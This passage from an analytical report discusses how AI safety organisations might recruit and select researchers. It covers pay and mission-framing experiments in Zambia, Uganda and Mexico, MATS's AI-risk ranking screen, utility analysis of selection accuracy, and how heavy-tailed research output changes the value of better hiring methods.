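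The highest figure attracted three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But it made women more likely to think the job was mainly about making money, and made those who had volunteered in health care less likely to apply. Promoters recruited with the highest figure did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years.

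Some of them may have left because their earnings disappointed them, not because they cared less. Ashraf and colleagues cite a 14-point gap from the same experiment as the effect of an unpleasant surprise about earnings. A woman who expected $59 a month and earned $9 had a good reason to quit, however much she wanted to help her neighbours.

### Mexico: a third more pay

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the recruitment of 350 community development agents in poor and often violent parts of Mexico. The government advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at 41 others. All applicants took a three-hour exam that included an IQ test and questions about their motivation for public service.

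According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the higher wage raised applicants' average IQ score by 0.19 standard deviations and their public service motivation by 0.09, so there was no sign of a trade-off between ability and motivation. But applicants answered the motivation questions while competing for the job, and those offered more money had more reason to sound public-spirited. The experiment also did not measure how well the people hired did the job.

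### Why the experiments disagree

| Country | What the advertisement changed | Applicants' social motivation | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | Career or service | Slightly lower, but equal among those hired | Better |
| Uganda | Expected earnings | Lower | Worse |
| Mexico | Wage | Slightly higher | Not measured |

The answer depends partly on what the offer implied about the job. In Uganda, the offer of high earnings suggested a sales job. The poster in Zambia advertised a career in public health, which could appeal to someone who wanted both to help people and to become a nurse.

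Screening also depends on the number of applicants. Ashraf and colleagues argue that very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modestly paid service job must care about it. Less able applicants may just need work. The less motivated applicants whom the career poster attracted were therefore mainly people the panels would have rejected anyway. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so it had much less opportunity to screen out such people.

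In a model by Dal Bó and colleagues, the effect of higher pay on applicants' motivation depends on how motivation and earning power are related in the population. People apply if the wage plus the value they place on public service exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose Ana values service at 1 and could earn 3 elsewhere, while Luis values it at 3 and could earn 8. At a wage of 3, only Ana applies. At a wage of 6, Luis applies too, and the average motivation of applicants rises from 1 to 2. This happens because the more motivated person also has better alternatives. If motivation and earning power are unrelated in the population, the model predicts that higher pay will reduce average motivation.

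The wording of an advertisement may often matter less than these experiments suggest. The slides for *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later study of health workers, report little effect from recruitment but clear effects from financial incentives and community monitoring.

An AI safety fellowship with 18 applicants for every offer is more like the Zambian case than the Ugandan one. It can probably advertise good pay and career prospects without getting less committed fellows, as long as it selects carefully and describes the work accurately.

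### Why AI safety employers care about the mission

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers want people who can lead work independently and who "care deeply about AI risk". Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with motives beyond pay. They want applicants to explain in their own words why the work matters, but don't insist on years of experience in AI safety.

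Hirers have good reason to care about shared aims because researchers are expected to work independently. A manager can check whether a researcher finished an assigned experiment, but senior researchers decide which experiments are worth running. If they mainly want publications, they may come to choose whichever experiments are easiest to publish.

Groups that handle sensitive information, such as unpublished ways to defeat a model's safeguards, also need people who will keep it confidential. This depends more on honesty and discretion than on agreement about AI risk, and limiting new employees' access protects the information more reliably than any questionnaire.

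Employers may also fear training someone who then leaves for an AI company. Deserranno's finding that socially motivated recruits stayed longer is some evidence that commitment helps, though Ugandan health promoters don't face the same temptations as machine learning researchers. Such a move may not be a loss, depending on the organisation's aims, since AI companies employ safety researchers too.

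### The MATS score for views on AI risk

MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship to rank a set of AI risks, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth as people they wanted, compared with 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Among the 2,199 applicants with a score, the scores predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of .65.

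MATS attributes most of this relationship to earlier selection stages, which removed many low scorers before mentors saw them. But among the 791 applicants who reached mentors on the empirical research track, the AUC was still .61, which is only slightly lower, and the margins of error overlap.

MATS considers the question an effective screen that takes little effort, and recommends keeping it. Using it as a strict cut-off to reject the bottom fifth would have excluded only about 17 of the 188 scored applicants whom mentors ranked. But as with MATS's other application scores, agreement between the scores and mentors' rankings doesn't show that high scorers did better research. The score may also measure knowledge more than commitment, since someone who has read a lot about AI safety will have a good idea of which risks the field takes most seriously.

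### Objections to screening for shared aims

Stated views are easy to imitate. An applicant can learn the expected ranking from a few blog posts or a chatbot, and the score will become less informative as more people do so. A low score would still identify applicants who had not made even that effort. This supports using the question to remove clearly unsuitable applicants, but not to choose between applicants who scored 85 and 95.

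The screen may also favour insiders. People with friends in AI safety already know its vocabulary and usual arguments, and people in Open Philanthropy's networks may have had a similar advantage on its work tests. In MATS's data, the number of types of AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, hardly predicted whether mentors ranked them (AUC .53). That is slightly reassuring, but it only shows that a long list of activities didn't help. An employer can reduce insiders' advantage by giving every applicant the same short reading before asking for their views.

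The most serious objection to a reference ranking is that it rewards conformity. Researchers disagree about which AI risks matter most, and a group that hires only people who agree with it is less likely to notice if it is wrong. It also undermines its own search for independent judgement. A small team does need some agreement about its purpose, or its members will work towards different goals, but people can share the aim of preventing a catastrophe while disagreeing about how one would happen.

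An employer can test whether applicants share its aim without rewarding the standard opinion. It could ask them to give the best argument against its research agenda and to say what evidence would change their minds. Graders would then score the reasoning, whatever the conclusion.

### Past choices as evidence

Past sacrifices are harder to fake than statements of commitment. BlueDot's hiring managers ideally want applicants whose career choices reflect their convictions, such as leaving a better-paid job or spending months on an unpaid project. These choices are evidence of commitment because most uncommitted people would be unwilling to make them.

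Suppose half of all applicants are committed to the mission, and 90% of them can write a convincing statement, but so can 70% of the others. A convincing statement then raises the chance that an applicant is committed only from 50% to 56%. Suppose instead that hirers look at past pay cuts, and that 30% of committed applicants have taken a large one for the cause, compared with 5% of the others. Having taken such a pay cut raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

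The absence of a pay cut is much weaker evidence. In the same example, an applicant who has not taken one still has a 42% chance of being committed. Many people have never had a high salary to give up, and those with children or debts may not be able to afford a pay cut. Employers should count a sacrifice in an applicant's favour without requiring one, and should judge it against what the applicant could afford.

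BlueDot suggests its own free 30-hour course as a "strong signal of motivation". It has an interest in promoting the course, but 30 hours is a real commitment that many people with jobs can manage. Finishing a course shows only that someone was interested enough to attend. MATS proposes asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed, which would give employers something they can check, as well as evidence of skill.

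## How much money is a more accurate hiring decision worth?

Better selection methods cost money and take staff time, so an employer needs to know what extra validity is worth. Psychologists call this calculation *utility analysis*. Taylor and Russell published an early version in 1939 that counts successful hires. To use their tables, an employer needs the validity of the test, the selection ratio, and the share of applicants who would succeed if hired at random.

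Suppose half of a research group's applicants would succeed in the job, and the group hires the tenth who score highest on a test with a validity of .25. According to the tables, 67% of the people hired will succeed, compared with 50% under random hiring.

This was a much more favorable assessment of tests than psychologists were used to. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) describes an index from 1928 that measured how far a test reduces the error in predicting each person's performance. On that index, a test with a validity of .25 is only 3% better than guessing. Both figures are correct, but an employer that hires only from the top of its list doesn't need an accurate forecast for every applicant.

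Taylor and Russell's method treats success as all or nothing, so a researcher who barely copes counts as much as the best in the group. The apparent benefit also depends on where the employer sets the threshold for success. If the threshold is low enough that 90% of applicants would meet it, the same test raises the success rate only from 90% to 96%, although the group hires the same people and gets the same work from them. The tables also leave out the value of good work and the cost of testing.

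### From validity to money

In 1949, Hubert Brogden replaced the success rate with the money value of performance. Cronbach and Gleser later developed the treatment of testing costs, and the result is known as the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula. Cabrera and Raju (2001) review the formula and its many extensions in *Utility Analysis*.

The derivation is short. As in the earlier examples, a person's expected advantage over the average applicant, in standard deviations, is validity × standardised test score. *SDy* is the standard deviation of the yearly money value of performance among people in the same job. Multiplying by SDy turns the expected advantage into money per year. Adding this up over everyone hired and the years they stay, then subtracting the cost of testing, gives

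gain = number hired × years stayed × validity × SDy × average standardised score of those hired − cost

If scores follow the bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, the average score of those hired is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the selection ratio. For the top tenth, this is .1755/.10, or 1.755.

Suppose a research group pays $200,000 a year and estimates SDy at 40% of salary, or $80,000. If it hires the top tenth of applicants using a method with a validity of .30, each hire is worth .30 × $80,000 × 1.755, or about $42,000 a year more than a random applicant. With a validity of .45, each hire is worth about $63,000 a year more. The better method should cost at most the extra $21,000 per hire for each year the hire stays.

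| Share of applicants hired | Average score of those hired | Yearly gain per hire, validity .30 | Yearly gain per hire, validity .45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | $19,000 | $29,000 |
| 20% | 1.40 | $34,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | 1.755 | $42,000 | $63,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | $64,000 | $96,000 |

For this group, attracting ten times as many applicants is worth about as much as raising validity from .30 to .45, if the new applicants are as good as the old ones. The averages are for large pools. When a group hires one person from ten applicants, the average is 1.54 instead of 1.755, which lowers the gain at a validity of .30 to $37,000.

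Brogden also showed that a test's validity equals the share of a perfect test's benefit that an employer gets by using it. A perfect test would be worth $140,000 a year per hire here, so a test with a validity of .30 would be worth 30% of that, or $42,000.

The formula assumes that test scores are normally distributed and linearly related to performance, that employers hire from the top score down, and that everyone accepts the offer. Cabrera and Raju report evidence that the relationship is linear, but candidates often turn down offers. Employers also usually know only how well a test predicts supervisors' ratings, so they have to assume that it predicts the money value of performance equally well.

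### Estimating SDy

The gain is proportional to SDy, the standard deviation of the yearly dollar value of employees' work, which is the hardest number to find. If employees produce things that an employer can count and price, the employer can calculate SDy from its accounts. For other jobs, Schmidt, Hunter, McKenzie and Muldrow proposed in 1979 that supervisors estimate the yearly value of the work of employees at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. On a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the median. If a supervisor values a median researcher's work at $400,000, an 85th-percentile researcher's at $540,000 and a 15th-percentile researcher's at $250,000, the gaps are $140,000 and $150,000, and their average gives an estimated SDy of $145,000.

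Supervisors often give very different answers, and some won't distinguish between a median employee and one at the 85th percentile. Burke and Frederick tried to reduce the disagreement by telling supervisors the average estimate for the median employee before asking about the other two percentiles. This makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since *Estimates of the Dollar Value of Employee Output in Utility Analyses* (1992) found evidence that the average estimate for the median employee is biased.

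Another method, CREPID, divides the average salary among the tasks in a job according to their importance, then multiplies each share by the employee's performance rating on that task. The quickest method is a rule of thumb from Hunter and Schmidt, who reviewed studies of employees' output and concluded that SDy is usually between 40% and 70% of average salary.

CREPID and the 40% rule tend to agree, while supervisors' percentile estimates are about 1.8 times as high, according to *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to the personnelSelectionUtility software package. The agreement between CREPID and the 40% rule is weak evidence that they are right, because both start from salary and treat the average employee's work as worth what the employer pays for it. Supervisors consider what an outside firm would charge for the work, including equipment, overheads and profit.

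SDy also tends to be higher in complex jobs, where people have more freedom in how they work. The software guide's rule for these jobs is 70% of salary. Applying it to the research example raises SDy to $140,000 and the value of the extra validity from $21,000 to $37,000 a year.

A few exceptional people can change SDy greatly. personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature* describes a 1998 study by Holling of German sales agents. Their sales followed a bell curve only if Holling left out four outliers. Including them raised SDy by 49% and the estimated benefit of selection by 88%. If research output is similarly skewed, a single SDy may be a poor summary of how much a hiring decision matters.

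### The programmer study

Schmidt and colleagues introduced the percentile method in a study of US government computer programmers, and their results revived interest in utility analysis. They estimated an SDy of $10,413 in 1979 dollars and a validity of .76 for the Programmer Aptitude Test. The government hired 618 programmers a year, who stayed for 9.69 years on average.

They didn't know how selective the government could be, so they calculated the gain for a range of selection ratios. personnelSelectionUtility's reconstruction puts the gain from testing one year's recruits, over their time in the job, at $83 million if the government hired the top 10% of applicants, $55 million if it hired the top 30%, and $17 million if it hired 80%.

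These figures compare the test with random hiring, and .76 is far above the validity of any method in the standard tables. With the 2022 estimate of .31 for ability tests, the $83 million falls to $34 million. If the test replaced unstructured interviews, which have a validity of .19, the gain would be $13 million, which is still a lot of money for a cheap test but less than a sixth of the original figure.

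### How later adjustments shrink the estimates

Few employers hire at random, so the most important correction is to compare a new method with the one already in use. Michael Sturman found that this correction alone reduced published estimates by an average of 59%.

*Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes* (Sturman and Judge, 1995) describes a company that hired 20 secretaries a year from about 600 applicants, using six tests of office skills with a combined validity of .33. The company could add two short ability tests, each with a validity of .29. Compared with random hiring, the two ability tests together were worth $1,447,468 over ten years. But adding them to the existing tests raised validity only from .33 to .40, which was worth $257,824. After further adjustments, including one for separate aspects of the job, the estimate fell to $118,358, or 8% of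 the first figure.

One of the two tests appeared to be worth $1.1 million on its own, but it overlapped so much with the office tests that it raised their validity by only .01. Its final value was $3,144 over ten years.

Refused offers reduce the gain because the employer has to go further down its list. Sturman and Judge cite a report that candidates accept fewer than 65% of offers in technical and engineering fields. If 35% of candidates refuse at random, an employer that wants to hire a tenth of its applicants must make offers to the top 15%, and the average score of those hired falls from 1.755 to 1.54. The loss is greater if the best candidates are the most likely to refuse, which is plausible because they have more alternatives.

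In 1983, John Boudreau added three financial corrections: more productive employees can increase other costs, such as materials or bonuses; companies pay tax on extra profit; and money that arrives later is worth less today. A research charity may pay no tax on its income, but a more productive researcher may well use more computing.

The table applies the main adjustments to the research example over five years, assuming that 15% of hires leave each year and that the group discounts future gains at 8%. Each row includes the adjustments above it.

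| Calculation | Five-year gain per hire |
|---|---|
| Validity of .45, compared with random hiring | $316,000 |
| Compared with the current method (validity .30) | $105,000 |
| 35% of candidates refuse offers at random | $92,000 |
| Some hires leave, and later gains count for less | $56,000 |

The better method is therefore worth at most $56,000 per hire to the group, or $5,600 per applicant if the group tests ten people for each post. This is 18% of the first figure, but it would cover a full day of paid testing for every applicant.

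Other adjustments raise the estimate. Boudreau pointed out that an employer normally uses a selection method for years, so the benefits build up as more of its staff are hired with it. Dismissing weak employees after probation can also raise the average performance of those who remain.

The usual calculation assumes that the better method's advantage lasts as long as the employee stays. Murphy (2012), in *How the unintended consequences of organizational interventions complicate the assessment*, considers this unlikely for most changes to how an organisation works. The Navy recruits whose work-sample scores stopped predicting performance within 18 months are a possible example of the advantage fading. If the advantage disappeared after two years, the $56,000 would fall to about $31,000.

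### Why managers distrust the figures

In *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, Latham and Whyte (1994) found that 143 experienced managers were less willing to adopt a valid selection method when they also saw an estimate of its financial benefits, even though the estimate was large. Psychologists had hoped that such estimates would persuade managers who had no interest in correlations. The managers responded better to information about validity, with or without a table showing how likely people with different scores were to succeed. Taylor and Russell had offered a similar kind of table in 1939.

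Whyte and Latham (1997), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis Revisited*, tried again with 41 managers, some of whom heard an expert explain the analysis and could ask him questions. Seeing the figures still reduced the managers' support. Cronshaw, who played the expert, suggested that managers may have felt they were getting a sales pitch. With 41 people in three groups, the study is also too small to show much about whether an explanation helps.

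Other researchers could not reproduce the original negative effect. *Is utility really futile?* (Carson, Henderson and Becker, 1998) reports two studies, with 145 and 186 people, that did not find it. Cabrera and Raju report that explaining the figures more clearly had a low to moderate positive effect in those studies. They describe a replication by Beckstein and Gilliland that used Latham and Whyte's materials and found no drop in support. But none of the studies they review found strong enthusiasm for utility analysis.

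So financial estimates probably don't reliably put managers off, but they don't persuade them much either. Some scepticism is reasonable when a claimed benefit of $1.4 million can shrink to $118,000 under closer examination. Managers may also care about things the formula omits. Boudreau's *Future Utility Analysis Research* (1995) describes a company that rejected a profitable bonus scheme partly because it would have been unfair to employees in other units.

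### When nobody sells the output

AI safety groups mostly give their research away, so they have no sales figures for calculating SDy. Armed forces have the same problem. For military jobs, Zeidner and Johnson set SDy at 40% of average salary, which they considered a conservative estimate.

Salary is a questionable guide to SDy at a charity. If a researcher would earn $120,000 at a charity and $200,000 at a company, the 40% rule gives an SDy of $48,000 at the charity and $80,000 at the company, even if the research is identical. A charity could instead ask its director or funders how much more they would pay each year for a researcher at the 85th percentile than for a median one. The answer estimates SDy directly, based on what the organisation values.

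An employer can sometimes measure a result it cares about without estimating SDy. Boudreau describes a study of a fast-food restaurant that could not link its costs to individual employees, so the researchers measured the size of frozen yogurt servings and calculated the savings on stock. A research group might similarly count serious errors that reach a final draft, though this would cover only part of a researcher's value.

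Murphy suggests describing the best and worst plausible outcomes, putting a rough money value on each, and placing the others between them. This method can include outcomes such as damage to a group's reputation, but the values will still be guesses.

A *break-even* calculation needs less precision because it finds only how large SDy must be for a method to pay for itself. With the adjustments in the table above, raising validity from .30 to .45 improves a hire's performance by a total of 0.70 standard deviations over five years. If the better method costs $10,000 per hire, it pays for itself when SDy is above about $14,000, or 7% of salary. SDy for researchers is almost certainly higher than that.

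This assumes that the method predicts the value of research as well as it predicts supervisors' ratings. Suppose that ratings correlate only .60 with the value of the research, and that the method predicts value only through what the ratings capture. The extra validity then shrinks from .15 to .09, and the break-even SDy rises to 12% of salary, which is still low.

Long trials are harder to justify. Open Philanthropy's three-month trial cost about a year's salary for each person it hired, before counting the useful work that trialists did. Under the earlier model of trials, 13 weeks of observation raise validity from .50 to .78. If a group then hires the best four of 12 equally promising trialists, those four will perform about 0.61 standard deviations better than four picked at random. With the same turnover and discounting, SDy would have to exceed 54% of salary to cover the trial's cost,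 so the trial would pay for itself under the 70% rule but not under the 40% rule.

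## How much more is accuracy worth if performance is heavy-tailed?

Psychologists usually apply the standard formula for the value of better selection as if performance followed a bell curve. On a bell curve, the best researcher in 100 is only somewhat better than the tenth best. If performance is *heavy-tailed*, a few people produce much of the total, and an employer that selects slightly more accurately could gain far more than the formula suggests.

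### The dispute over the shape of performance

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) collected 198 samples of output from 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether each sample was fitted better by a bell curve or a *power law*, a distribution whose tail is so heavy that a handful of people can outproduce everyone else. In their largest study, they counted papers by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields. The power law fitted better in every field, usually by a very large margin.

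This is good evidence against a bell curve but weak evidence for a power law. Everyone in the study of researchers had at least one paper and the average was about two, so the counts could hardly have been symmetrical. O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared only two shapes, and a power law can easily fit the data better than a bell curve without being the best description.

Aguinis revised the conclusion five years later. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions in 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, the best description was a distribution with an exponential tail, which thins out faster than a power law. They link each shape to a way in which output builds up:

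- An exponential tail appears when people add to their output at different but steady rates.
- A *log-normal* distribution, a skewed distribution whose logarithm is normal, appears when success breeds success, so that past output multiplies future output.
- A power law appears when a few people have sudden, huge jumps in output.

Research performance seems more skewed than performance in most of the other work that Joo, Aguinis and colleagues (2022) studied. Their paper, *HRM's financial value from obtaining more star performers*, reports that an exponential tail best fitted 52% of 60 samples of researchers, while a log-normal or power law best fitted 32%. Among samples of athletes and coaches, the figures were 90% and 6%.

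Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, favour the log-normal. They studied the most successful German fighter pilots of the Second World War, American winners of research grants, and Olympic medallists. In all five main datasets, the log-normal passed their test of fit and the power law failed. However, they compared the distributions on the largest share of each dataset that the log-normal could fit, which gave the log-normal an advantage. A geometric distribution, the whole-number equivalent of an exponential tail, also passed in two datasets.

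Beck, Beatty and Sackett objected in 2014 that the shape of the distribution depends on how researchers measure performance. Their paper includes measures without heavy tails, such as call centre employees' time per call and basketball players' points per minute on court. Total career points would be much more unequal, because good players get more minutes and longer careers. An employer hiring someone for three years should care about output over those three years, which is probably less skewed than lifetime output.

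### How much the top 1% produce

The share of total output that the best people produce matters more to a hirer than the name of the distribution. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), an informal review of the research, compares this share across many kinds of output.

| Output | Share produced by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in start-ups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% |
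| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 7.2% |
| An exponential distribution, for comparison | 5.6% |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 4.0% |
| Work in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 1.8% (corrected) |
| Work in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.5% (corrected) |

The last two rows correct an arithmetic error. Daniel and Todd say the top 1% of workers produce 3.7% of the output in medium-complexity jobs and 3.0% in low-complexity jobs. But they also report that output in these jobs follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 32% and 19% of the mean, which would make the top 1%'s shares only half as large. Their table also has the top fifth of workers in low-complexity jobs producing 51% of the output, which is impossible if even the best worker in 10,000 produces only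 1.7 times as much as the median.

Daniel and Todd argued that thin-tailed and heavy-tailed output can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the top 1% produce similar shares among cooks (3.7%) and scientists (4.0% of papers). After the correction, the top scientists' share is about twice the top cooks' share. Daniel and Todd's broader point still holds, because heavy-tailed kinds of output differ from each other by much more than that.

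### The value of accuracy when output is log-normal

The log-normal is the easiest skewed distribution to work with. Suppose the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of σ and correlates r with a normally distributed test score. Among applicants who score x standard deviations above average, log output is normal, with a mean rσx above the overall mean and a variance of σ²(1 − r²). The average of a log-normal variable is exp(mean + variance/2), so these applicants' expected output, as a multiple of the average applicant's, is

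exp(rσx − r²σ²/2)

Each extra point on the test therefore raises expected output by a constant percentage, whereas on a bell curve it adds a constant amount.

Now suppose the employer hires everyone who scores above a cut-off c. Multiplying the bell curve of scores by the expression above gives the same bell curve moved to the right by rσ. The area above c is then Φ(rσ − c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Dividing by the share of applicants hired gives

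average output of those hired = Φ(rσ − c) / Φ(−c)

again as a multiple of the average applicant's output. If the employer hires the top tenth, c is 1.28. With an r of .30 and a σ of 1, the top of the fraction is Φ(−.98), or .163, and dividing by .10 gives 1.63.

The table compares three values of σ with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 40% of average output, in line with the 40% rule for SDy.

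| Distribution of output | r = .30 | r = .45 | r = .60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 1.63 | 2.03 | 2.48 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 2.48 | 3.51 | 4.67 |

Raising r from .45 to .60 is worth 11% of the average applicant's output if performance follows a bell curve, 45% if it is heavy-tailed with σ = 1, and 116% if σ = 2. If average output is worth $200,000 a year, the same improvement in accuracy is worth $21,000, $90,000 or $232,000 a year per hire.

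### How much of the spread is foreseeable

The table gives the same result for an r of .60 with a σ of 1 as for an r of .30 with a σ of 2, because the formula uses r and σ only as a product, rσ. This product is the spread in log output that an employer can foresee from the predictor. Luck raises σ by making past results more unequal, but it lowers r in proportion, so the product doesn't change. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* gives the example of lottery winnings, which are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance. So a huge gap between the best and the median researcher doesn't mean that an employer could get that much more output by choosing more carefully.

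Daniel and Todd describe a model by Sinatra and colleagues, fitted to 2,887 physicists with long careers, that separates luck from lasting differences between scientists. In the model, a paper's citations are the product of a factor for the scientist and a random factor for the paper. For a single paper, the random factor accounts for about 82% of the variance in log citations. Over a career it mostly averages out, leaving differences in how many papers scientists write and how many citations their papers usually get.

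In this model, σ is about 0.57 for the number of papers in a career and 0.87 for total citations. A σ of 1 is therefore a reasonable round figure for long-run research output, though perhaps slightly high. A σ of 2 is closer to the figure for bestselling novels. The physicists had all published for at least 20 years, so these figures leave out people who gave up research. Including them would make output more unequal, but an employer comparing applicants who all intend to stay in research has less reason to do so.

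Theory also gives reason to expect a large foreseeable spread in research. If a project succeeds only when every step goes right, small differences in skill compound. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right will finish 35% of ten-step projects, while someone with a 95% chance will finish 60%. Economists call this *O-ring production*, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

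Multiplying abilities doesn't always produce a heavy tail, though. Suppose output is the product of intelligence and effort, and each has a standard deviation of 15% of its mean. The top 1% of people then produce less than 2% of the total, about the same as among cooks. The tail is heavy only if there are many factors or the factors vary a lot.

80,000 Hours seems to overstate the difference when it suggests that, in fields such as research, moving from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile of ability could multiply someone's expected output several times. In the citation data, the 90th percentile has about 1.5 times as many citations as the 80th, and the 95th has about twice as many. The gap in *expected* output is smaller, because nobody knows in advance exactly which percentile someone will reach.

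### When the extra accuracy pays for a costly trial

Cheap improvements, such as a better scoring guide, are worth making even if performance follows a bell curve. Heavy tails matter most when deciding whether to use expensive methods, such as Open Philanthropy's three-month trial.

The table extends the earlier calculation for that trial to log-normal output, assuming the trial raises the correlation with log output from .50 to .78. It shows how much more the best four of 12 trialists would produce than four picked at random. The last column gives the value of the gain over five years, using the same turnover and discounting as before and assuming an average trialist's output is worth what the group pays.

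| Distribution of output | Extra output from the trial | Five-year value, in years of salary |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 24% | 0.7 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 32% | 1.0 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 65% | 2.0 |

A trial that costs a year's salary per hire loses money if performance follows a bell curve, breaks even if σ is 0.5 and clearly pays for itself if σ is 1. The trial is easier to justify when a group is hiring someone to set its research direction than when it is hiring people to run well-defined experiments. For the experiments, σ is probably nearer 0.5, because there is a limit to how much better one person can do them than another.

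The validity of .78 used in this calculation is optimistic. It came from a model of how well managers can judge current performance, and good work over three months may be a much weaker predictor of research output years later.

### The trap in borrowing published validities

Almost all the validities in the standard tables are correlations with supervisors' ratings. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded ratings from their data because employers often train or instruct raters to fit their ratings to a bell curve. The evidence for heavy tails and the evidence for validity therefore come from different measures of performance.

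A rating scale also has a maximum. A manager who gives an excellent researcher 5 out of 5 cannot give 50 to someone ten times as productive. Ratings may therefore behave more like the logarithm of output than like output itself. If a predictor correlates r with log output, its correlation with raw output is

rσ / √(exp(σ²) − 1)

This correlation is about .76r if σ is 1 and .27r if σ is 2. It falls because expected output rises increasingly steeply with the score, and because a few extreme results dominate the variance.

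The linear formula overstates the gain if an analyst multiplies the large standard deviation of raw output by a validity taken from studies of ratings. If σ is 2, the standard deviation of output is 7.3 times the mean. For the top tenth of applicants and a validity of .30, the formula gives a gain of .30 × 7.3 × 1.755, or 3.9 times average output, while the true gain is 1.5 times. If σ is 1, the error is small, because the formula gives 0.69 and the true gain is 0.63.

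For research, a bigger problem is that predictors forecast output less well than this formula implies. In the data on graduate admission tests, quantitative scores correlated .47 with faculty ratings. If ratings behaved like log citations with a σ of 0.87, the formula would give a correlation with raw citations of about .38, but the actual correlation was .23. Skew explains only part of the drop from .47 to .23, so ratings and citations must also measure different things.

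A group that cares about long-run output would do better to start from a validity of .2 to .3, which seems realistic for raw research output. With a σ of 0.87, those figures correspond to correlations of about .24 and .37 with log output. Applicants scoring in the top tenth would then produce about 1.4 or 1.7 times the average. Raising validity from .2 to .3 would therefore still bring a large gain, about a quarter of an average researcher's output per hire each year.

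### An attempt to price star performers

Joo and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure how heavy tails affect the value of selection. They applied the standard formula to 206 samples of output covering 824,924 workers, and estimated SDy in six ways. Two methods set it at 40% and 70% of average salary. Three used the gaps between percentiles of output, up to the 85th, 97th or 99th percentile. The last used the standard deviation of all workers' output, including star performers.

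After excluding three extreme samples, Joo and colleagues found that the last method's estimate of the value of selection was, on average, 9.08 times the estimate from the 40% rule, 4.94 times that from the 70% rule, and 2.76 times that from the 85th-percentile method. For researchers, the ratios were 12.46, 7.34 and 4.12. Joo and colleagues conclude that standard methods often greatly underestimate the value of hiring stars.

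Part of the ninefold difference comes from an assumption Joo and colleagues made to convert output into money. Using a ratio from a 1986 study by Burke and Frederick, they assumed that SDy under the 85th-percentile method is 2.75 times SDy under the 40% rule. This multiplies the comparison with the 40% rule by 2.75 regardless of how much stars produce. The 2.76 figure from the comparison with the 85th-percentile method is a better guide to what their output data add.

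Joo and colleagues also report diminishing returns from the very best performers, because the last method gave values close to those of the 97th- and 99th-percentile methods (average multiples of 1.25 and 0.54). This doesn't follow, because they were comparing ways of estimating SDy. A close match shows only that a percentile method approximates the standard deviation well, not how much the top 1% of workers contribute. The 0.54 also can't be read as an ordinary ratio, because they recorded −2 instead of 0.5 when the last method gave half the value of another. A doubling in one sample and a halving in another therefore average to zero.

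The validity trap also affects their calculation. They used validities of .30 to .50 from earlier meta-analyses, with .50 in seven of nine scenarios. Each comparison uses the same validity on both sides, so validity nearly cancels out of the multiples. But validity for raw output should fall as the tail gets heavier, so the multiples are too high, especially for the most skewed samples.

*Understanding HRM financial value from obtaining more star performers* summarises the four commentaries that followed. Sturman, Fan and Shim accepted the mathematics but argued that nobody can check the financial predictions, so the study is more useful for developing theory than for showing that stars are worth more. Kulik warned that an employer focused on individual output may attract "brilliant jerks" who achieve it at their colleagues' expense. Biron pointed out that the study leaves out any shortage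 of talented people, which affects what an employer gains from hiring them.

The fourth commentator, Huselid, asked in *Integrating utility analysis and workforce strategy research* (2023) why managers don't capture such large gains if they exist. Managers told Huselid that they valued top performers but found it exceptionally hard to find and keep them. Top performers may also demand much of the value they create as pay, and Joo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deduct this pay. Huselid added that the study probably overstates the return to selection alone, because good people also need good training and management to perform well.

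### Whether the predictor still works at the top

A group that hires only the top scorer needs a test that distinguishes excellent applicants from very good ones. Suppose r is .45 and σ is 1. The top 1% of scorers will produce about 3.0 times the average. But if the test is too easy to rank applicants within the top tenth, the group has to pick among them at random. Its hires will then produce only 2.0 times the average, so it loses about half the gain over hiring at random from all applicants.

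Some predictors still work among exceptional people. Daniel and Todd cite a study of competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later. If that percentage holds across the range, someone who scored 20 points higher would have about 2.4 times as many citations. But most hiring tests don't have problems as hard as the Olympiad's, and grant panels have had trouble choosing among applicants with strong records.

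### Whether one person's output adds to other people's

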